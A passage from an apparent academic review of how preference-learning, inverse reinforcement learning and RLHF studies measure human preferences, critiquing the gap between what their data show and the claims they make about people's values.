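| Uninformed start: trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed start: advice accepted, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
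| Uninformed start: willingness to rely (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

With the informed start, adapting to the player brought no measurable benefit, and players were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the fixed one. With the uninformed start, players trusted the adaptive adviser more, accepted more of its advice, and felt less frustrated. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

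The second experiment is weaker evidence for *personal* alignment than it looks. In a 12-person forerunner, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the two advisers that did not adapt took their weights from the uninformed starting belief, so they treated health and time as equally important. The second experiment appears to have done the same. Most players put health first, so advice based on equal weights would have seemed reckless to nearly all of them. The adaptive adviser may have done better by learning what the players had in common. The first experiment comes closer to testing whether adapting to each individual helps, because even its fixed adviser apparently used typical players' weights. That experiment found no benefit, but all the players were students at one university, and a more varied group might have gained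 more.

Before each mission, players moved a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. Bhat and colleagues used the slider to calculate team performance, but they do not report how well it agreed with the fitted weight. A high correlation would have been evidence, from a quite different method, that the fitted weight reflected players' preferences.

The fitted number usually stands for "preferences" in the 2023 paper and for "values" in the 2024 paper. The book chapter that contains the simulation defines value alignment as "the degree of dynamic goal alignment within a task", which is accurate but much narrower than most readers would expect. The chapter also reports a study of 24 people with the same averages as the second experiment. These appear to be the same participants, so the chapter should not count as a replication.

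These data support, at most, the narrow guidance claim that players in this game preferred advice that used the fitted weight to advice that apparently treated health and time as equal. A value claim would need evidence from outside the game, because a person who takes risks with an animated soldier may be very careful with a real one. Still, Bhat and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly assumed that aligning a robot's goals with a person's is beneficial. They tested this assumption on people and reported a case in which it failed.

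### Handing out the values

Researchers don't know how much weight a player really puts on health, so they can't measure how far the estimate was from the truth. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by assigning each participant the values that the robots had to learn.

One study used a game in which a human commander oversees three robot scouts that have to cross an unknown map of 400 tiles. The four goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Before the game, the experimenters showed each participant one of seven sets of percentages for how much each goal mattered. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except collecting resources. The scouts' initial estimate was 25% for each goal. In each round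 of feedback, they proposed three moves, and the participant accepted or rejected each one.

The program that controls the scouts learns from this feedback using two assumptions. The first is that a participant is more likely to accept a move that serves heavily weighted goals. The second is that participants are trying to teach, so the program looks for weights that would make the actual combination of acceptances and rejections more helpful than the alternatives. For example, if a participant accepts only the move towards a suspicious device, the program raises the weight on investigating devices. Participants gave about 16 rounds of feedback on average.

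The 135 participants whose results Yuan and colleagues analysed were in three equal groups. One saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief explanation of what each move would achieve, and the last saw a full explanation that included the costs. The researchers compared the program's ranking of the four goals with the assigned ranking, using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is:

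(1 + tau) / 2

Tau was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. These values correspond to 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Four goals make six pairs, so the program ordered between 3.6 and 4.5 of them correctly on average. The conversion is approximate because several of the assigned sets contained ties, and a tied pair has no right order. Yuan and colleagues describe the result as "correctly ranking at least 60% of goals' importance", but the 60% refers to pairs of goals, not individual goals.

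The improvement from 60% to 70% or more must have come from better feedback by participants who had seen an explanation, because the program learned in the same way in all three groups. Participants given full explanations also became better at telling which goals the scouts were pursuing. The researchers found no difference in trust between the groups, and left the effect on task performance to future work.

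These data don't support any of the four claims about the participants' own preferences, because the participants were acting on percentages that someone else had chosen. A participant who loved exploring might have had to reject every move that explored. The data do support a partial ranking claim about the assigned percentages. The design is also useful because it combines feedback from real people with a known right answer, which makes the program's mistakes visible.

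### Comparing movements, and inventing the person

Researchers can also get a known right answer by simulating the person, which is common in work on comparisons between two movements. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied such comparisons to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their stated aim was to learn reward functions "encoding a human's preferences for how a dynamical system should act". They explain that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, guide a robot arm with many joints, or put a number on how good a movement is, so comparisons suit such tasks.

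However, each answer contains little information. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, puts the maximum at one bit per comparison, which is enough to halve the list of possible reward functions. Answers from inconsistent people contain much less. If someone picks the option they prefer 73% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, an answer to an evenly balanced question is worth 0.16 bits, so it takes about six to match one reliable answer.

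Engineers therefore choose the questions carefully. The algorithm of Sadigh and colleagues keeps a range of possible reward functions and asks the question that should rule out the most. Choosing each question takes time, so the method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) prepares several at once. In many such methods, the reward function is a weighted sum of features an engineer listed, such as speed and distance from other cars. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces this sum with a more flexible function.

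To test such an algorithm in simulation, researchers choose a set of weights to serve as a simulated driver's true preferences. A program answers the questions for this driver, usually with a choice model like Bradley–Terry, and the algorithm tries to recover the weights. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions. The cosine can be high even when the recovered weights contain errors that matter. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on keeping a distance, and the algorithm recovers 0.8 and 0.6. The cosine is 0.96, but the recovered weights wrongly rank speed above distance.

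Simulations like this are a sensible way to test an algorithm because researchers can run thousands of them and see exactly how far each estimate is from the truth. But the simulated driver usually chooses by the same formula that the algorithm assumes, and cares only about the features on the engineer's list. A good score then shows that the algorithm would work if people were like that. The simulation in the chapter by Bhat and colleagues has the same limit, because its simulated players decide according to the model of trust and weights that the adviser uses to interpret them. A harder test would simulate people who break the assumptions by getting tired or by caring about something that is not on the list.

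At least four of the studies described here, those by Nikolaidis and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Bhat and colleagues, use both simulated people and real participants. Four studies are too few to show how many papers use only simulated people, but they show why readers should check whether a result came from simulated or real people. The abstract by Sadigh and colleagues states that their algorithm "converges faster to the desired reward" before it mentions the user study with real people, and researchers can measure distance from the desired reward only when they know what that reward is.

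The results from simulated drivers don't support any claim about people's preferences. A user study can support a response claim. It can also support a guidance claim about the roads and manoeuvres tested if participants prefer driving based on the learned weights to driving based on other weights. The papers' stated aims are broader. Bıyık and Sadigh want to "recover humans' preferences of how a robot should act", and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses almost the same words.

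### When the labels come from other models

Small groups of people cannot label enough data to train a large neural network. In two projects from 2026, language models supplied most of the labels instead.

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that evaluates videos of robots. It scores a robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5 and picks the better of two attempts. It also judges answers to questions about the videos, to test whether it has understood the scene. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the 181,692 training examples, and people labelled a further 7,030 for testing. On a sample of 1,000 test examples, the correlation with people's labels was 0.42 for the model's scores and 0.55 for its choices between pairs.

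In about a fifth of the pairs, GPT-5-mini's labels were inconsistent because it gave one item the higher score but picked the other in a direct comparison. The researchers changed the scores to match the comparisons, which removed these reversals from the training data. They also proved that, before rounding, the changed scores are at least as close to the true scores as the original ones were. But the proof assumes that the comparisons give the true order, and consistent labels can still be wrong.

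This model predicts how people judge robots' progress with moderate accuracy, which supports a response claim. Such predictions can help an engineer check whether a robot loaded a dishwasher, but they are weak evidence of what its owner would like. Two people can agree that the robot loaded the dishwasher and disagree about whether it should have rinsed the plates first. Wang, Zhan and colleagues also used their model to guide a system that generates videos of robots doing tasks. Annotators preferred the resulting videos to those from an earlier reward model in about 69% of 68 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

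In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) study choices closer to what most people mean by values. Their benchmark has 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. To build each scene, the researchers took attributes such as age, country and occupation from respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. Language models then wrote the situation, the possible actions and the affected people's reactions. The researchers used another prompt to extract from these reactions the value each action puts first, such as privacy or safety.

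A language model filtered the material at each stage, and its decisions agreed well with those made by two of the paper's authors. One author also spent about 30 hours looking through the images. But these checks only cover whether a scene is realistic and whether a label fits the reactions. A language model generated the opinions about the robot and attributed them to real survey respondents, who had supplied their ages and jobs.

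Ten models that engineers use in robotics tended to choose actions with safety labels over actions with privacy labels. The researchers then told each model to put a particular value first. When that value conflicted with the model's usual choice, the models picked a matching action 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking at random. The instructions had some effect, since a model that always kept to its usual choice would have scored zero, but not enough to steer a robot.

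The benchmark from Han and colleagues lets engineers test whether a robot's planner follows an instruction about values, which the earlier studies did not do. Its results are about the models and support none of the four claims about people. Han and colleagues do not claim to have measured what householders want.

One result also hints at how well such labels carry over to data from people. Training on the benchmark raised a small model's score from 18% to 78% on new scenes with conflicting instructions, but only from 48% to 54% on a separate test whose labels come from correlations with people's own value scores. Part of the difference must come from the change of task, since the second test uses a different list of values and written answers instead of pictures. Asking householders about a few hundred of the scenes would show more directly how often they agree with the labels.

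## What inverse reinforcement learning studies measure

The demonstrations that Nikolaidis and colleagues collected fit more than one reward function. Nearly all work with inverse reinforcement learning has this problem, which limits what researchers can learn about people's preferences from the method.

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program takes demonstrations and an assumption about how people choose. It returns a reward function and usually a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

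Researchers can score the result of inverse reinforcement learning by comparing either the program's behaviour or its learned reward function with the person's. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so studies of real people generally have to compare behaviour.

### Matching a driver

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that people who drive well still can't say exactly how much weight they give to speed, distance and staying in lane. They assume that the driver's reward function is a weighted sum of features on a known list, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. Their program adds up how much of each feature the driver gets over time, with later moments counting slightly less. The reward for any way of driving is then:

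(weight 1 × total of feature 1) + (weight 2 × total of feature 2) + ...

A program that produces the same totals as the driver therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the driver spends 60% of the time in the right-hand lane and never crashes, a program that does the same earns as much reward as the driver, whether the driver likes that lane or doesn't care about it.

To match the totals, the algorithm looks for weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights give the driver more than a tiny lead. A random mixture of the policies on the list then does almost as well as the driver under any weights. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

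Abbeel and Ng first tested their program on a simulated grid with rewards they had generated, so they could measure what share of the expert's reward the program earned. In the second test, one of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was "nice" and another was "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. This test had no true reward function, so Abbeel and Ng reported feature totals and judged that the program mimicked every style. In the nice style, the driver and the program both spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. The match was less close in the nasty style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the program spent 32%.

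The "middle lane" style shows that the weights may reveal little about a driver's preferences. The driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the program did the same. The learned weights were −0.51 for the right-hand lane and −0.28 for the left. Nothing in the demonstration suggests that the driver disliked the right-hand lane more, since the car never entered either. The difference presumably comes from the policies the algorithm happened to try. Abbeel and Ng think the weights generally make intuitive sense, but note that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

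Their theorem supports a conditional guidance claim but not a ranking claim. If the driver cares only about features on the list, the program will serve the driver about as well as the driver's own driving would on the same kind of road. If the list omits something, the possible shortfall grows with how much the driver cares about it. The experiment tells us little about anyone's preferences, because an author was acting out five roles and presumably did not want to crash even when a role called for it.

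### Predicting taxi routes

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained their model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

The model describes each route by 22 counts, such as miles on motorways and number of left turns. Many different mixtures of routes would match the drivers' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture that matches the counts and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. This gives a simple formula:

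P(route) is proportional to exp(total reward of the route)

With only two routes to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Given a trip's start and end points, the model predicted a route that shared, on average, 78.8% of its distance with the real one. An earlier IRL method scored 75.3%, and a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route scored 72.4%. Most of the score therefore comes from knowing the destination and assuming drivers take the fastest route, and the learned weights add about six percentage points.

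That gain on new trips supports a response claim. Ziebart and colleagues describe their subject as drivers' "route preferences", which is harder to support. They fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the weights may not describe any one of them, and passengers may have chosen some of the routes. They suggest using the model to recommend routes, but they did not test whether drivers liked its recommendations. They are as careful as Abbeel and Ng about the reward function itself. They call recovering the exact weights "ill-posed" and point out that every route is optimal if every weight is zero.

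### Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user likes A best, then B, then C, but a robot has learned the order A, C, B. As long as the robot can reach A, it goes there and looks perfectly aligned. If someone closes off A, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

Watching the robot after A closes would reveal this mistake. A subtler kind of ambiguity, called potential shaping, survives even if researchers watch someone for ever in the same environment. It changes a reward function R into R′ by the rule:

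R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. The potential, Φ, can assign any number to each situation, and γ sets how much less later rewards count. The potential added on entering a situation is subtracted on leaving it, so the total for a complete route depends on Φ only at its start and end. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which behaviour is best, provided Φ is 0 wherever the task can end.

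Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to an office through corridor A or corridor B, and γ is 1. The "plain" reward function below is the owner's. In the "shaped" one, Φ is 10 in corridor A and 0 everywhere else.

| Step or route | Plain | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Storeroom to A | 0 | 10 |
| A to office | 1 | −9 |
| **Whole route through A** | **1** | **1** |
| Storeroom to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
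| B to office | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole route through B** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Stopping in A, if that becomes possible | 0 | 10 |

Both functions favour the route through A. If the owner chooses routes as the model of Ziebart and colleagues assumes, her demonstrations go through A 62% of the time under either function, so no number of them can distinguish the two functions. Then somebody installs a parking bay in corridor A, so that the task can end there. A robot with the plain function still delivers the parcel, because stopping earns 0, but a robot with the shaped function parks in the corridor and keeps its 10.

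In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function each kind of data leaves. Their results describe the best case, because they assume unlimited data and people whose choices exactly match the algorithm's assumptions.

| Data | What the data cannot settle |
|---|---|
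| Every best action in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions of someone who errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole routes, with Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping with equal potential at all starting points, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
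| Comparisons of parts of routes, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of parts of routes, without errors | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks everything but their order and sign |

People who make errors reveal more about their preferences than people who don't. If someone picks the better route 99% of the time, the gap in reward between the routes is large, and if they pick it 55% of the time, the gap is small. The choices of someone who never errs reveal only which route is better. But error rates reveal the size of the gap only if the errors have the assumed form.

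In the parcel example, asking the owner to compare two parts of routes would distinguish her plain function from the shaped one. The plain function ranks "storeroom to B" above "storeroom to A", and the shaped function reverses that order. The question works only if she judges each part by what happens on it and not by where it leads.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Most kinds of data are good enough if an engineer wants only a policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because an engineer who knows that someone prefers A to B and B to C still can't tell whether that person would swap B for a coin toss between A and C.

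The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 average 1, and so do rewards of 10 and −8, so the demonstrations fit both pairs. If the action always leads to the second outcome in a new environment, its reward there is 1 under the first pair and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions have changed, such data put essentially no limit on the average rewards. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where a step ends as well as where it starts. The researchers suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

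Two inverse reinforcement learning models can fit the same demonstrations equally well but predict opposite answers to a new question, such as "Would you rather the robot stopped here?" This is a problem mainly for ranking claims, which have to hold for new questions.

### Skilled at getting it, or bad at avoiding it

Potential shaping assumes that researchers know how people turn their preferences into actions. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. A rational person with reward function R maximises R, but so does a perfectly anti-rational person with reward function −R, who always does what is worst according to −R. The two behave identically in every environment,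 so observing them in more environments does not help to tell them apart.

The same thing happens in the Bradley–Terry model if the consistency parameter β can be negative. With β at −1, scores of −2 and −1 give the first option a 73% chance of being chosen, the same as scores of 2 and 1 with β at 1. Ana may pick thrillers because she likes them, or she may hate them and tend to pick the films she likes less.

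Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation does not break the tie, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. "Rational with R" and "anti-rational with −R" differ by only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that at every moment she wants exactly what she is doing. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine or chocolate. They acknowledge that their argument for this last point is informal.

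A modest assumption about human rationality can rule out some accounts of what Ana wants, but it may not be enough to settle the question. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational Ana. It still allows an Ana who wants exactly what she does at every moment, because on that account she never makes a mistake.

Another modest-sounding assumption is that people come within some fixed amount of the best they could do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes it in a list of assumptions and the reward functions that fit each. The assumption does not even determine which of two options a person prefers. Suppose the parcel owner always uses corridor A, and we assume that she loses at most 0.3 through her choices. If we reverse her reward function, A is worth −1 and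 B is worth −0.5, so she loses 0.5 by using A, which exceeds the limit. But if we also halve those values, she loses only 0.25, so a reward function on which she prefers B fits the assumption.

The model of Ziebart and colleagues does determine the direction, leaving only the ambiguities in the table above. However, it relies on a strong assumption about exactly how often people make mistakes of each size.

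The harder cases are also more common than anti-rationality. Suppose Ana watches a fourth episode at one in the morning every Friday. She may enjoy staying up late, or she may want to sleep and fail to stop. A claim about what Ana values depends on whether these late nights are mistakes. Assuming that she chooses better than chance doesn't settle this, because in both cases she gets what she wants most of the time.

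Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences from behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a minimal set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data. But their argument shows that behaviour alone cannot support an IRL study's claim about what people want. The study also needs an assumption about how people's behaviour departs from their preferences, and evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the behavioural data.

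### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Several researchers have tried to score the learned reward function itself instead of the behaviour it produces. The best-known method is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), by Gleave and colleagues. It first converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes any potential shaping. It then takes a set of possible steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards the two functions give to them. The distance is:

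√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones. Suppose the user who ranks A, B, C gives them 3, 2 and 1, and the robot has learned 3, 1 and 2. If the set contains every step equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC detects the mistake while the robot still behaves perfectly by going to A.

Gleave and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze where a moving point must get around a wall. They trained reward functions on synthetic data generated from the true reward function, then trained new agents on each learned function. Scores closer to zero are better.

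| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true one | True score of a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| Learned by IRL, from situations only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Learned by IRL, from situations and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |

The IRL method also trains an agent alongside the reward function, and those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward function. A researcher who looked only at their behaviour would have concluded that IRL had learned the right reward. This result comes from one IRL method in one maze, but it shows that the problem occurs in practice as well as in theory.

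EPIC has weaknesses of its own. Because it ignores shaping, it gives a distance of 0 between the plain and shaped functions in the parcel example, which disagree once the robot can park in corridor A. The distance also depends on which steps researchers include. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true function was only 0.02 when measured on steps from random wandering, but an agent trained on it scored −30.4. When they added steps from an expert who went round the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates learned functions on steps unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

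Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also puts upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, the most true reward someone could lose by relying on the learned function. In small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimated values can still be hard to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, although the real distance is 0. The estimate for an exactly opposite function was 1.7, so the two estimates were in the right order.

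All these distances judge a learned reward function by comparing it with the true one, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge researchers rarely have outside benchmarks. They suggest training reward functions by several methods and trusting the largest group that agree with each other. This convergent evidence has the weakness that Campbell and Fiske found in the schoolchildren's ratings, because methods that share an assumption about how people choose may agree on the same wrong answer.

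The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward function with a person's ranking, so it doesn't require a true reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) have someone rank several courses of events. They then rank the same ones by the reward function and compare the two rankings with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. In their example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash is then worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked, though most people would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

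Including gambles is useful because they show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. If the reward function came from demonstrations, a high coefficient would also be evidence for a ranking claim, because ranking events is a different kind of response from demonstrating. The coefficient would not show that the ranking reflects what the person wants, and it covers only the events the person ranked.

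Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Participants chose which of two reward functions better matched a ranking of 12 recorded runs of a simple game. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The ranking stood in for an expert's but came from the game's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient is useful when the ranking is right, but doesn't show how well it works with rankings from real people.

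### Acting when several reward functions fit

Most algorithms pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose keeping all of them and choosing the output with the smallest worst-case error. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much more a user values one journey than another, and the reward functions that fit imply differences anywhere from −2 to 6. The robust answer is the midpoint, 2, because it can be wrong by at most 4, and any other answer could be wrong by more. Lazzati and Metelli call this worst-case error the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. Reporting it would improve many IRL papers, since an estimate of 2 that could be wrong by 4 doesn't establish which journey the user prefers.

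The method is less reassuring when reward functions can contain very large numbers. Suppose the parcel robot can stop in corridor A, and only the plain and shaped functions fit. Delivering the parcel loses nothing if the plain function is true but 9 if the shaped one is. Stopping loses 1 if the plain function is true and nothing if the shaped one is, so the cautious choice is to leave the parcel in the corridor. If the list also includes a function with a potential of −100 in corridor A, stopping could lose 101, and the cautious choice is to deliver. With no limit on the potential, both options could lose any amount.

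*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that this can happen to every available policy at once unless researchers limit the size of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli keep each reward between 0 and 1. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the robust choice depend partly on a number that did not come from the person. The centroid paper instead generalises behaviour to new environments using a centroid, which is roughly the average of the reward functions that fit.

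More varied data can also shrink the set of reward functions that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators and proves that this set gets steadily smaller as demonstrations accumulate. Its tests use a simulated grid and fine-tuning a language model. The approach makes sense if all the demonstrators are pursuing the same thing with different degrees of skill, which researchers can ensure in a simulation. But two real drivers who take different routes may differ in skill or in what they want, and a program that assumes they differ only in skill will treat one driver's preference as a mistake.

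## What studies of language models trained on human feedback measure

Engineers who train a language model on human feedback usually combine the choices of dozens of raters into one reward model. When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. The engineers have to assume something about why the raters differ, as they would for a program that learns from two drivers.

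Studies of language models trained on human feedback report up to three numbers as measures of human preference. Rater agreement is how often two people pick the same answer from a pair. Reward model accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer a rater picked, on comparisons not used in training. The win rate is how often raters prefer the trained model's answers to those from another source. Agreement is a form of reliability, accuracy is evidence for a response claim, and a win rate is evidence for a guidance claim about the raters.

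### From video games to assistants

Engineers first used this kind of training on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. While practising each task, the program learned a reward function from these comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

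Christiano and colleagues judged success mainly by each task's own score, such as points in the game, which the program never saw. The program scored nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results on the games were mixed, and in one game the program trained on people's choices never got past the first level. The scores measure how well contractors conveyed a goal that the researchers had given them, much like the assigned percentages in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Contractors were supposed to follow that goal even if they enjoyed watching the robot fall over, so the "human preferences" in the title are mostly judgments about which clip fits a description better.

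One experiment came closer to measuring what someone wanted. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which no score existed. They compared 900 pairs of clips themselves in under an hour, and the robot learned to do backflips. This result supports a narrow guidance claim about the researchers.

OpenAI later applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers defined the task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They trained the labelers to agree with them, monitored how often the labelers did, and dismissed the worst performers. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also labeled, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers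 agreed with one another 73% of the time.

These figures show that labelers can learn to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers do. The figures are weaker evidence of which summaries the labelers would have liked without training, since the researchers kept the labelers who agreed with them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many kinds of request. Its InstructGPT models started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. About 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular people, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted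 the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop is good evidence that the response claim extends to other labelers hired in the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually clear that training aligned their model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly the contractors who labeled the data and the researchers themselves, and not to human values in any wider sense. Their abstract is less careful, because it describes a way of aligning models with "user intent". The contractors had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts intended, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses may have been wrong.

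In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to converse with a model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them for agreement. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

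The lower figure does not necessarily mean worse data. Stiennon and colleagues wanted labelers to apply one definition of a good summary, so disagreement was a fault to correct. Bai and colleagues wanted crowdworkers' own intuitions, and training them to agree would have replaced some of those intuitions with the researchers'.

| Study | Rater agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
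| Stiennon and colleagues | 72% between labelers | 66.5% on news summaries, where labelers agree 66.9% | 61% for the smaller model over summaries by the posts' authors |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% between labelers | 72.4% on the same labelers, 69.6% on others | 85% over GPT-3, 71% over GPT-3 with examples in its prompt |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | 74%, 70% and 67% on three sets of data | About 57% over professional writers |

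Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance (about 50%) on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The crowdworkers therefore ranked responses in partly opposite orders, depending on which question the researchers asked. A reward model trained on both sets could predict both kinds of choice, but a claim that people prefer A to B still has to specify the question, because the same people might call A more helpful and B less harmful.

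One heading in the paper's introduction is "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". The evidence under it, mostly scores on tests of language and programming, can support the claim that training on crowdworkers' choices has many benefits, but not the claim about human values. The paper deliberately doesn't define "helpful" and "harmless", and it doesn't examine whether the crowdworkers would endorse their choices on reflection.

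### The highest accuracy a reward model could reach

Raters disagree with each other, which limits how accurately even the best possible reward model could predict one rater's choice. An accuracy of 72% is therefore better than it sounds. In OpenAI's two studies, pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time.

For any pair of answers, let m be the probability that a rater picks the more popular one. Two raters agree if both pick it or both pick the other, so the probability of agreement is:

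m² + (1 − m)²

A reward model matches raters most often when it always gives the more popular answer the higher score. It then matches a randomly chosen rater with probability m, the share of raters who prefer that answer.

If m is the same for every pair, agreement of 73% requires m to be about 0.84, because 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. The highest possible accuracy is then 84%.

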